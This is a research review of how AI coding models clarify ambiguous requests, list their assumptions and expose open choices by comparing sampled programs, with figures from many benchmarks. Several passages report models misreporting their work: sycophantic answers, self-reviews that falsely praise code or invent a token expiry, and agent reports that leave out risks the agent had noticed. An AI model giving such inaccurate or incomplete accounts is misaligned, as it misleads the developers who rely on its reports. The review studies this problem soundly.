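The rule described earlier compares the minutes a question takes with the rework it is likely to save, and the result depends partly on how a model groups its questions. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured this on short programming problems. When a problem lacked several details, GPT5-Coder tended to ask about them together, and it recovered 95% of the missing details in an average of 1.5 turns each. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about one detail at a time and recovered 64% in an average of 2.4 turns. A list of questions takes longer to read than a single one, but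 it interrupts the client only once.

Li and colleagues also report that vague terms, such as "clean up", cause more trouble than missing facts, but their evidence is weak. Without clarification, GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the problems with a vague term and 9.8–10.4% of those with a missing goal or condition, a difference of five or six problems on a set the size of HumanEval. Pu and colleagues found the same pattern in longer tasks, which makes the claim more credible.

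The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) by preventing the models from asking questions. They took 84 of the incomplete tasks that Pu and colleagues had built and supplied the missing detail partway through, as an afterthought from the user. The table shows how often the models succeeded at least once in three attempts, for each point at which the detail arrived. A goal is what the user wants delivered, an input is the data to use, and a constraint is a rule to follow.

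| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tasks with online tools | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, tasks with online tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, code repair | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

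In the tasks with online tools, learning the goal halfway through was almost useless. These tasks took only 6–20 actions and usually had one correct approach, so a wrong start used up most of the run. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The code-repair results contradict this, because models did better with a detail that arrived 90% of the way through than with no detail at all. This is probably because a model can rewrite code until it submits it, whereas some other actions are hard to undo. Each code-repair row covers only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model, which is probably why some early answers appear to beat complete instructions.

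Models still waste work when answers arrive late. In code repair, the average number of actions that a fully informed model would not have taken rose from 0.7 when the detail arrived 10% of the way through the task to 10.4 when it arrived 90% of the way through.

Gulati and colleagues also tracked when models chose to ask questions in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming about halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Sonnet 4.5 completed more of the tasks than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%) despite asking less often and later. The two models differ in too many other ways for this to show that Sonnet 4.5's questions were better.

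*SWE-Clar* found that its two cheaper models performed much worse when they could alternate between asking and coding than when they had to finish their questions first. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 26% of the tasks instead of 49%, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 13% instead of 39%. Both also scored lower on the questions about requirements. The paper suggests that the models may have confused abandoned assumptions with current requirements, but it did not test this explanation. Stronger models might cope better.

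Asking every question before looking at anything doesn't work either. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests without letting it inspect the databases, and the share of blockers it resolved dropped from 61% to 11%. For example, it could hardly ask which of seven similar rating columns to use without knowing that they existed. SWE-Clar's better procedure avoids both problems by letting the model read the files while it asks questions and start building only afterwards. On this evidence, a model should explore first, then ask, and then write code. It should still ask about a serious gap it finds late, at least when it can revise the code.

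### Training models to ask

If models ask poor questions because training never rewarded good ones, changing the reward should help. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open-weight model, separately on 120 database query tasks and 120 software tasks. Each question that addressed a blocker earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end, the model also received a reward equal to the fraction of blockers it had resolved. Its questions and success rate both improved on 30 held-out tasks per domain. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something more general than what to ask about databases.

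The size of the penalty determines how freely such a model will ask. In a task with four blockers, a question that identifies a blocker earns 0.3 points immediately and another 0.25 at the end, while a useless question loses 0.1. Asking raises the expected score if the chance *p* of identifying a blocker satisfies 0.55*p* > 0.1(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed about 15%. At that threshold, a model asks between five and six useless questions for each useful one. Many clients would lose patience, so a product would need a larger penalty than this experiment used.

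Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, aimed for fewer questions. Tools such as ClarifyGPT and CONTRA find questions by comparing several candidate programs. CLARITI, the model in this study, instead learned to write questions directly from a bug report, and a separate coding agent then used the answers. Rewarding CLARITI whenever the agent fixed the bug would have required a full repair attempt for every set of questions, which the researchers considered too expensive. They rewarded four properties of the questions themselves:

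- the report did not already contain the answer;
- the questions were specific to the report and did not repeat one another;
- the user could answer them;
- they asked for information that tends to matter for a repair.

The user can probably supply a Python version or an error message, but not the order in which internal components run. To find out which information matters, the researchers removed different kinds of information from 700 reports and estimated how strongly each kind predicted success. Error messages had the highest estimate, but the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking.

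The coding agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs when it worked from 250 shortened reports without any questions, and 41.6% when it had the full reports. With the shortened reports, it fixed 36.8% when CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions, and 35.6%, or three fewer bugs, when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1. CLARITI, a trained model with 8 billion parameters, therefore did about as well as a much larger general model while asking 41% fewer questions. By the calculation used for SWE-Clar, CLARITI's questions closed 75% of the gap between the results with shortened and full reports.

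The researchers then removed parts of the reward. Without the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4%, and they conclude that unanswerable questions do harm. Their figures don't establish this, because the result is still slightly above the 22.4% for no questions, and the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. With another version, trained without the reward for relevance, the agent fixed 32.0%, although this version obtained about the same number of answers per report, just under one. Something other than the number of answers must explain the difference, perhaps which questions the users could answer.

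### What developers tell their models

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. In the October version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such errors, the assistant should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This resembles the cost rule because it directs questions to the actions where a wrong guess would matter, but it gives no threshold for asking. OpenAI also describes most of the Spec as guidelines that users and developers can override, so the developer of a coding product can tell the model to ask less.

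OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an 18 August update to the Spec that includes clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. This guidance is relevant to software because a design can contain a false premise, such as a wrong description of what a library returns.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and describes helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions" rather than "naive instruction-following". A model that followed this principle would not assume that the literal request covers everything the client wants. But the principle could support either asking a question or confidently guessing the client's real intention, so the choice depends largely on whether the model recognises when it doesn't know. Opus 4.6 often failed to recognise this in HiL-Bench's software tasks, where its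 questions resolved about a third of the blockers.

These documents are evidence of what the companies want. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. GPT-5.4 resolved only 27% of the blockers in the same tasks, even though OpenAI had told its models to ask clarifying questions well before then.

### Clients who always know the answer

In nearly all of these experiments, someone has written the right answer in advance, and the simulated client supplies it immediately. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. The simulated user said it didn't know when a bug report lacked the requested detail, but the team had deliberately started from complete reports.

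Even a simulated client with the full specification makes mistakes. In SWE-Clar, the supervisor sent back 561 of the client's 4,418 draft replies for revision. About 300 of those drafts were wrong, and about 58 of the revised replies were still wrong or had become wrong in revision. A real client who misremembers a rule has no supervisor with the correct version, so a model that follows the client's answer faithfully will build the wrong thing.

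Simulated clients can also be less helpful than people. In HiL-Bench, the simulated client resolves only one blocker when a question covers two, and it replies "irrelevant question" to sensible but broad questions. A human colleague would probably answer a broad question by explaining what was unusual about the task. Some models might therefore do better with a good colleague than they do on the benchmark.

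Real clients also change their requirements during a job. When an Upwork client had done so, the researchers used the final version, so the simulated client's requirements stayed fixed. In the original conversations, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged within the first quarter of the exchange. The others came later, in some cases perhaps because the client had only then thought of them, and a model could not have discovered those by asking earlier.

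A client who has never thought about how long a login session should last may reply "whatever you think is best". The model then has to choose a value, and the client will know what it chose only if the model reports it. HiL-Bench excludes such cases because it requires every blocker to have a single correct resolution.

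## Tests of methods that make the model list its assumptions

A list of assumptions shows the client what the model chose, without anyone having to answer questions in advance. But the list helps only if the model identifies its own choices and describes the code accurately.

### From a list to a corrected program

AssumptionMiner makes such lists for short Python programs. Wu presents the tool as producing the code and the list together, but in the published algorithm the model writes the code first. A second call then sends the request and the finished code to a model, which has to audit the code in two stages:

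1. List every design decision in the code that the request did not require, and name a realistic alternative to each.
2. Put each decision into a record with fixed fields.

Naming an alternative makes the model check that there was a choice. The second call reads finished code, so it should work equally well on code that a person or another model wrote. But this also means the list is an interpretation of the code and gives little evidence of how the first model arrived at that code.

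This is a record for the password hashing in the login example. Wu supplies the category, description, alternatives and function name, and the other values are illustrative.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| ID | A1 |
| Category | Security |
| Description | The code hashes passwords with MD5, a broken algorithm |
| Rationale | MD5 comes with Python and needs no extra package |
| Alternatives | bcrypt; SHA-256 |
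| Code reference | `hash_password`, lines 4–5 |
| Confidence | 0.95 |
| Severity | High |

The model fills in every field except the code reference, which a separate program adds by searching the code for the main words in the description and alternatives. The program searches only the kinds of statement that suit the assumption's category, such as assignments and function calls for a performance assumption, and then narrows the match to the smallest relevant piece.

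The program found roughly the right lines for 56.9% of 109 assumptions whose locations two developers had checked. A plain keyword search found them for 60.6%, though it marked slightly looser regions. Letting a language model choose the lines raised the figure to 64.2%, so even the best version pointed to the wrong place for more than a third of the assumptions.

The links are most useful when the developer corrects an assumption. If the developer changes MD5 to bcrypt in the record, AssumptionMiner sends the model only the linked lines, with five lines of context on each side, and puts the rewritten lines back into the program. In the login example, the edit distance (roughly, the share of the text that changed) was 0.40, compared with 0.85 when the model rewrote the whole function.

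Across all 180 tasks, the average edit distance was 0.24, but only 83.3% of the corrected programs compiled. When Wu gave a model the whole program and asked it to make the change, every program compiled and the edit distance was 0.31. For short programs like these, the simpler method seems to offer the better tradeoff.

Most failures occurred because correcting one assumption broke code tied to another. In the login example, the lines that return False on a bad password depended on the old hashing code. Compiling is also a weak test of whether such a correction works. Bcrypt normally mixes fresh random data into each hash, so a login function that hashes the entered password again and compares the result with the stored hash would compile but reject every user. Wu leaves tests of whether the corrected programs work to future research.

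### What the scores measure

Wu's benchmark has 180 tasks and 676 reference assumptions, or 3.8 per task. The best combination of open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, reached an F1 of 0.816 under a lenient rule that checks only the kind of decision. An entry counts as correct if its category matches that of a reference assumption for the same task that is not yet matched. Suppose one reference assumption is that the two-number function returns an empty list when no pair exists, which Wu classes as error policy. A model that instead reported a different error-handling choice would get full credit.

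The lenient score is much less impressive than it looks. A program that read nothing and always reported one assumption each about input validation, error policy, performance and data format would get an F1 of about 0.82, as good as the best combination of models. These four categories are so common in Wu's tasks that about 572 of the program's 720 entries would be correct.

The strict rule also requires a sentence-comparison program to rate the two descriptions as nearly the same in meaning. Under this rule, the combined models had an F1 score of 0.662, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B alone had 0.654. The combined models' score implies that about 450 of their 689 entries matched a reference assumption and about 240 did not. They missed about 225 of the 676 reference assumptions.

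These figures are approximate because the comparison program makes mistakes. Wu chose the program's similarity threshold using 30 pairs of descriptions that an author had labelled by hand. The best threshold agreed with the labels on 24 pairs.

The results for security and persistence are weaker, and they rest on only five security assumptions and eight persistence assumptions. Even under the lenient rule, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.50 on security. It proposed seven security assumptions, three of which were right, and missed two of the five on the reference list. It scored 0.67 on persistence. Wu's example of a missed persistence assumption is the line `users = {}`, which creates an empty table in memory. Nothing in the line refers to storage, so it's easy to overlook that the accounts will be lost when the program stops.

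Some of the false security entries are worse than omissions. In one, the model listed a one-hour expiry for login tokens, but the code set no expiry. A developer reading that entry would probably stop worrying about stolen tokens. Wu suggests requiring the model to cite supporting code before it lists a security assumption, which seems a sensible rule for every category.

A developer without the tool can still ask a model to list its assumptions. In preliminary experiments on 30 tasks, a plain request to do this scored 0.41, and the two-stage prompt scored 0.59. Asking the model to reason step by step scored 0.56, so most of the two-stage prompt's gain may come from making the model think before it answers. Asking the model what questions it would have asked the user before coding scored 0.37, which is unsurprising because those questions concern what might matter rather than what the code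 does.

The comparison also favours the two-stage prompt because GPT-4o wrote the reference lists using that same prompt, with the same six categories. A plain list could contain good observations that fit the reference lists badly.

### A reference list that GPT-4o wrote

Recall here is the share of GPT-4o's reported assumptions that a list contains, not the share of all real assumptions. If GPT-4o missed an assumption, another model isn't penalized for missing it too, and listing it counts as a false positive.

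For example, GPT-4o's four assumptions about the two-number function include that it returns positions, but not that it counts them from zero. A program that counted from one would also satisfy the prompt but would return different numbers. An extractor that reported counting from zero as a separate assumption could receive a lower precision score even though it was correct.

The two developers who checked the lists for 30 of the tasks spent about four hours each on the 111 entries and removed only two as invalid. This is good evidence that most entries are real assumptions. But the developers checked only the listed entries, so their review can't show how many assumptions were missing.

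With the same prompt, GPT-4o scored only 0.806 under the strict rule against reference lists it had written itself. Matching errors and the clean-up of the reference lists probably explain some of the shortfall, but GPT-4o's lists may also vary between runs.

A better reference would come from people who read the code without seeing any model's list, or from choices that software can count. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study, takes the second approach. The researchers intend to extract every new external library from a program's import statements and installation commands, then calculate the share that the coding tool named in its message to the user. This share would be recall in the ordinary sense, though only for libraries, which are one kind of choice. The researchers will compare tools given no disclosure instruction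 with tools told to list every new library, and they expect even the latter to omit some.

Even a perfect list could be too long to review. Wu's programs average about 11 lines, with roughly one listed assumption for every three lines. At that rate, a 1,000-line program would have about 350. Developers could use the severity field to decide which to read first, but the model assigns the severity ratings. Wu did not test whether those ratings are accurate or whether developers make better decisions with the tool.

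### Hidden assumptions in the requirement

One can also look for assumptions before any code exists, when a correction requires only a change of wording. Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, define a hidden assumption as something a competent software architect would have to take as true to implement a requirement correctly, but which the requirement does not state. Their tool has six layers:

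1. BERT, a small language model, flags words whose meaning seems unsettled, such as "quickly".
2. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, writes down the assumption behind each word, what could go wrong if it is false, and a question for the analyst.
3. A classifier assigns the assumption to one of six categories, such as performance or security.
4. The larger model proposes three to five possible answers.
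5. The analyst picks an answer, writes another one, or asks for the question in plainer English.
6. The program inserts the answer into the requirement in place of the vague word.

Singh and colleagues tested HiddenLens on requirements from a collection of 312, which has 847 annotated assumptions. It scored an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a search for vague keywords and 0.62 for a language model with a simple prompt. Adding the BERT layer to the simple prompt raised the score only to 0.65. The rest of the improvement came from adding worked examples to the prompt, first without their reasoning and then with it, so a team could probably get most of the benefit from a better prompt alone.

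The test contains no requirements that were already clear, because the script Singh and colleagues used to build the collection sent each requirement to a language model for annotation and skipped any in which the model found no assumptions. The tool's precision on this test therefore doesn't measure how often it raises needless questions about clear requirements. Such questions are likely because the first layer flags every word that scores above 60% of the highest score in its sentence, so it always flags the highest-scoring word, however precise the sentence is.

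The scoring is also weak because it accepts a predicted assumption if its wording overlaps enough with an annotated one. Two sentences that differ only in response time could easily match, even if one specified 200 milliseconds and the other two seconds. This matters because the paper itself gives both values, and 500 milliseconds, as the assumption behind "quickly". The model can detect that a limit is missing, but any number it supplies is an assumption about what was intended.

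The paper's case study of a hospital system presents a neat table of rewritten requirements, such as displaying a patient record within 200 milliseconds under normal load, but the tool's actual output was much messier. One sentence required administrators to "update at least 95% of staff schedules staff schedules regularly", and another contained a sample answer meant to help the analyst. The output also specified reports in Excel format, which the original requirements had not mentioned. A coding model given this text would have new gaps to fill, and some details in the text would look like firm decisions by the client.

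HiddenLens also can't predict which choice a coding model will make. It might generate a good question about "quickly" but none about keeping sessions in memory, because no word in the request hints at that choice. Reading the code afterwards, as AssumptionMiner does, is better suited to finding such choices.

### Listed assumptions and failing programs

An assumption list would be most useful if it helped predict which programs would fail. Jahan and Wang looked for this connection in *How Does ChatGPT Make Assumptions When Creating Erroneous Programs?*, a paper from the 2025 ASE software engineering conference. For each of the 164 HumanEval exercises, they asked a model for up to three pieces of missing information that would help it, and for its current assumption about each. The model wrote the program in a separate step. The abstract names the model as GPT-4o, but the method description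 specifies the smaller GPT-4o mini.

Seventeen programs failed their tests. Jahan and Wang compared each failure with the assumptions the model had listed for that exercise:

| What went wrong | Programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model listed a wrong assumption | 4 | It ignored minus signs when adding up digits |
| The model made a wrong assumption but did not list it | 3 | It allowed an empty word at the end of a split sentence |
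| The listed assumption was right but the code broke it | 5 | It listed the first Fibonacci number as 0, but the code raised an error there |
| The error had another cause | 5 | It returned the smallest matching position instead of the largest |

The paper counts the failures in the first three rows and concludes that 71% of all failures involved assumptions. If a developer had read and corrected every list before the model wrote any code, they could have prevented at most the four failures in the first row, or 24%. They would have had to read up to 492 assumptions, about 123 for each failure prevented.

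Jahan and Wang checked only the lists for failing programs. We don't know how many of the 147 successful programs also had a wrong assumption in their lists, so the study can't show whether a program is more likely to fail when its list contains one. The limit of three assumptions may explain why some of the harmful ones were missing.

For the five programs in the third row, a developer who approved the model's list would have approved something the program did not do. The paper treats these as cases where the model understood the exercise but could not carry out its own plan. But the description of the method suggests that the model did not have the list when it wrote the code. If so, it may have made one choice in the list and another in the program.

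### Whether the listed assumption shaped the output

A model asked about its assumptions may describe what influenced its answer, or it may give a plausible account that has little connection to that answer. The best evidence on this comes from conversation, not programming. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied why models are sycophantic, meaning that they affirm users too readily. They asked models to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a user was seeking things such as validation or information.

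The researchers then trained probes, simple formulas that predict such a rating from a model's internal activity as it reads the message. Each probe also gives a direction for steering the model. Adding the direction for "this user wants emotional support" to Llama's internal activity should make the model act more as though that were true.

Steering Llama towards assumptions such as validation-seeking generally made its answers more validating, and steering it towards information-seeking generally made them less so. The consistency of these effects is evidence that the ratings are connected with the model's behaviour. In another test, the researchers added a sentence telling the model to make or avoid an assumption, and the matching probe responded as expected in 61 of 63 cases.

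Still, this doesn't show that a model can report its own reasons. Cheng and colleagues point out that the probes might have detected related features of the language, or that some unidentified factor could cause both the assumption and the behaviour. Contrary to their prediction, steering the model to assume that users wanted objectivity made its answers more evasive. The effects on factual questions were weak, perhaps because changing an assumption about the user can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

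Many of the probes for Llama used ratings by GPT-4o or Gemini, and these ratings still predicted Llama's internal activity fairly well. The smallest Llama model tested produced ratings too poor to be useful, and a larger Llama's ratings worked best for it. A rating can therefore be a useful guide to what a model is doing even when a different model produced it. This is a reason to try a stronger model as the auditor of software, at least when a small model has written the code.

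Asking models to rate the user before replying could also make their replies more sycophantic than usual. A coding model that lists its assumptions first may likewise write a different program than it otherwise would. That program might be better, but we can't use the list to learn what the model would have assumed in an ordinary run. AssumptionMiner avoids this problem by auditing finished code.

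A model can describe its assumption accurately and the assumption can still be wrong. Cheng and colleagues showed people messages phrased to seek reassurance. People thought the writer wanted emotional support or encouragement in 94% of responses about a conversation with another person, but expected this kind of reply in only 58% of responses about an AI system. The models' ratings resembled people's ratings for human conversations. The researchers attribute this to training on conversations between people, which is similar to the explanation that models choose certain defaults in code because those choices are typical.

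Assumptions are easier to check in software than in conversation because one can run the software. If a record states that the function returns 0 for the first Fibonacci number, calling the function once shows whether it does. The call wouldn't show why the model made that choice, so the record's "rationale" field would remain unverified, but a developer doesn't need the reason to know what the program will do. AssumptionMiner could generate a test for each record and delete or correct the records that fail their tests, but Wu did not include such a step.

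### Open-ended review and direct questions

The simplest way to get a list of assumptions is to ask the model to review its work. In an informal test reported in Vagabond Research's article *The Bug That Shipped* (March 2026), five models wrote code for ten common tasks and then reviewed it. On average, only about 13% of the time did they mention the serious problems that would appear in production. When asked directly about the relevant situation, they explained the problem every time.

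In one task, the models wrote a function that retries a failed request to another service, waiting one second, then two, then four between attempts. If many clients' requests failed at about the same time, the clients could retry together and overload the service just as it recovered. Depending on the model, 4–63% of reviews mentioned this risk. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used the function simultaneously, the models described the overload and recommended adding a random delay.

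Another task was a scheduler for jobs such as daily emails. The code relied on an unstated assumption that only one copy of the program would run. It protected its list of jobs from interference within one copy, but two copies would each send every email. Four of the five models never mentioned this problem in their reviews, and the fifth did so 8% of the time.

A third review falsely praised a function for handling the rows of a database table one at a time. The function actually loaded all the rows into memory before copying them to a file. When asked about a table with 500 million rows, the models calculated that the program would run out of memory. As with the invented token expiry, the review could have persuaded a developer that a real danger didn't exist.

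KatanaLarp (2026), who posted the same article with its methodology, reports over 3,700 trials of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. The trials cover only ten situations, which the author chose because they often cause trouble, so the 13% applies to those situations and not to code in general. The models also reviewed their code in the same session they wrote it in, so the test can't show whether a fresh session would do better.

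The 100% needs even more caution, because a question about 1,000 simultaneous clients reveals most of the answer. The article doesn't report asking the same question about code that already handled that situation, so we can't tell whether the models recognised the fault or would have found something to criticise in any program. The result does suggest that the models had the knowledge needed to explain the problem once the question pointed to it.

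A more careful study, which did include correct code, found the same weakness in general reviews. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave each of ten models 2,180 finished changes to real projects, half of them wrong. Each wrong change was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewing models, which sometimes judged their own work, were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

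Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong changes. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Telling a lenient reviewer to be stricter might therefore produce more objections without making them more accurate. The wrong changes broke detailed written requirements, so the study doesn't directly measure unstated assumptions. Those are presumably harder to find because there is no text to compare the code with.

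More specific information helped. When Cuadron and Gupta told models only that verification had failed and let them try once more, the models repaired 28–60% of the newly failing tests, compared with 8–30% when they moved on to the next request without a message. For two models studied more closely, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed. A developer will probably get more failures fixed by reporting what went wrong than by repeatedly asking whether everything is correct.

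In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap between what agents volunteer and what they can explain when asked. They had coding agents work on 37 software repairs and wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened, including failures, decisions and remaining risks. The agents answered 93.6% of them correctly. A reader with the agents' routine reports could answer only 52.0%, while the same reader with the full record of the work could answer 92.7%.

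While repairing Django, a system for building websites, one agent noticed that some sites could crash when a user changed a password and then returned on another device, but its reports left this out. Across 30 repairs that passed their hidden tests, the gap between the reports and the full record was 34.8 percentage points, even after a final step in which the agents had to assess the remaining risks.

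These questions cover more than assumptions, including details, such as the names of test scripts, that a supervisor may not need. But the gap was about as large, at 36 points, for questions that two language models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. Xu and colleagues drew their questions from the record of the work, so the agents had already encountered or done everything they were asked about. The 93.6% therefore doesn't cover choices that an agent made without noticing.

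More often than not, the reports had mentioned the missing information, but in too little detail to be useful. Adding a bare mention of an event didn't help readers answer questions about it, but adding evidence from the record did. A note that "the login system manages sessions" would also be too vague, because the developer needs to know that sessions are stored in memory and that a restart logs everyone out. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that reports state what an agent's actions establish. For example, an agent that has started a program with a mock client should report only that it did so, not that the program works.

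Vagabond Research acknowledges that direct questions have a drawback, since a developer who knows to ask about simultaneous retries would probably have noticed the missing random delay anyway. But some useful questions require only knowledge of the business. A shop owner who has never heard of database cursors can still tell a model that the order table has 500 million rows and that two copies of the program will run. A team could keep a short list of such facts and ask the model what would break under each one. Measuring how many false alarms this produces would require asking the same questions about programs that already handle those conditions.

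## Tests of methods that compare several answers to one request

A model's list of its own assumptions can omit important ones. A developer may still find them by submitting the same request several times and comparing how the resulting programs behave, which doesn't require the model to explain its choices. If the programs behave differently, the request probably left something unspecified.

*GuardRails* (Pawagi and Kumar, 2023) gives the example of a function that should return the first non-zero value in a list of numbers. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote several versions. When the list had no non-zero value, one version returned 0.0 and two others raised different types of error. A developer who saw only one version might not realise there had been a choice.

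GuardRails runs several versions of the same function on many generated inputs, finds the inputs on which they differ, such as an empty list, and asks the programmer for the correct output. Copilot's chat feature also proposed tests with empty lists, but it filled in the expected output itself. On 15 functions with known ambiguities, GuardRails found 69–93% of the ambiguous kinds of input, depending on how much detail the description contained, and the chat feature found 49–68%. These figures are from the best of five runs, so a single run would probably find fewer.

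GuardRails also flagged a list containing only NaN, the special value for "not a number". The first two versions would both return NaN for this list, and the comparison counts the results as different only because NaN does not equal itself. This was a false alarm, but the description does fail to specify whether NaN counts as a non-zero value.

### Measuring disagreement

Semantic entropy expresses the amount of disagreement as one number. Put answers that behave alike into the same group, and let *p* be each group's share of the answers. The entropy is then

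*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. Suppose a requirements document tells the system to "remove the record", and a model produces ten readings of it. Six delete the record permanently, and four keep it but hide it from users. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If all ten readings agree, it is zero. A split of nine to one gives 0.33, and ten different readings give 2.30.

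When the answers are programs, the grouping depends on the inputs used to run them. If no input triggers a lookup of the record after its deletion, all ten programs fall into one group and the entropy is zero. Automatically written tests often have this weakness. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) had three models write 600 test suites for 40 small tasks that each left one choice open. Of these suites, 42.7% contained no test that could distinguish the two readings.

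### Incoherence and the error rate

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use a measure that is easier to relate to mistakes. They define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two programs, sampled independently, give different outputs on a randomly generated input. The error rate is the probability that one sampled program gives a wrong output on such an input. It must be at least half the incoherence:

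1. If two programs give different outputs and only one output is correct, at least one program is wrong.
2. The probability of disagreement is therefore no greater than the probability that the first program is wrong plus the probability that the second is.
3. Both programs come from the same model and request, so these two probabilities are equal. If each is *E* and the incoherence is *I*, then *I* ≤ 2*E*, which means *E* ≥ *I*/2.

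An input might delete a record and then search for it. With the six-to-four split, two sampled programs disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the error rate is at least half that, or 24%. The actual rate is 40% if the client wanted permanent deletion and 60% if the client wanted the record hidden. If all the programs make the same mistake, the incoherence and the bound are both zero, but the error rate is 100%.

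Valentin and colleagues point out that their method never raises a false alarm, but this depends on the first step's assumption that each task has one correct program. A client who never considered what the function should do with an empty list might accept either an error or 0.0. If one program raises an error and another returns 0.0, the disagreement reveals an open choice, and neither program is wrong.

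The researchers tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. When a model's programs for a task contained errors, they disagreed 69% of the time on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. Agreement was modest evidence that the programs were correct. On MBPP the average error rate was 19% when the programs agreed, compared with 30% overall, and on HumanEval it was 5% compared with 11%.

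Incoherence was much better at ranking the models. Its rankings had correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 with rankings by actual errors, where 1 would mean an identical order. Ranking is easier because a measure that misses a third of every model's faulty tasks can still put the models in the right order.

More samples catch more errors, with diminishing returns. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Programs per task | Faulty MBPP tasks flagged | Faulty HumanEval tasks flagged | Price for all of MBPP |
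|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | 70% | $8.81 |
| 50 | 81% | 82% | $43.95 |

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, was far cheaper. Going from 0.2 to 1.0 raised the share of faulty MBPP tasks flagged from 54% to 81% at almost the same price. All these figures come from inputs that the researchers made by altering the benchmarks' test inputs, and a developer with a new request would have no such test inputs to alter.

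### Turning disagreement into questions

Some methods ask people about inputs on which candidate programs disagree. Mitsui traces this practice to programming by example, in which software infers a program from sample inputs and outputs. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to programs written by a language model and asks its questions in ordinary language. The model writes some test inputs, and a program makes more by changing these slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. The model then writes several solutions. If their outputs differ, the model is given one solution from each group with matching outputs, works out what in the request could have caused the difference, and asks the user about it. For example, if a request to sort a list produces both ascending and descending programs, the model asks which order the user wants.

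The check flagged 140 of 427 MBPP problems, with an average of 2.85 questions each. With answers from ten people, GPT-4's share of correct programs rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. With a tool that asked questions about every request, the share rose only to 73.8%. However, the participants could see the unit tests and expected outputs, which showed them the intended behaviour for every problem.

Programs can also disagree because one of them has a bug, and a question about a bug wastes the user's time. CONTRA, released in October 2026, tries to filter out such questions. The method of Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, has five steps:

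1. The model lists possible questions over several rounds and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that do not concern required behaviour or that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
4. It keeps the question only if, on some input, at least two programs in one set agree on an output and at least two in the other set agree on a different one.
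5. It asks the surviving questions one at a time, skipping any that earlier replies have settled.

The fourth step is close to an automatic test of Wu's third condition, that another choice would change observable behaviour. It would discard a question about a variable name, because all six programs would behave alike. It could also discard a question about whether to use MD5 or bcrypt if the inputs only test whether a login succeeds.

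The benchmark had 419 incomplete tasks and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per task. GPT-4o judged whether each question matched one marked as necessary in the benchmark. The table gives averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides when to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| A second agent reviews that decision | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
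| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

About five in six of ClarifyGPT's questions were not among the necessary ones, which supports the worry about bugs. CONTRA was better on every measure but still missed 62% of the necessary questions. Checking questions by running the programs also removed some good ones. Without that check, GPT-5-mini's recall rose from 34.6% to 38.9%, while its precision fell from 36.2% to 28.0%.

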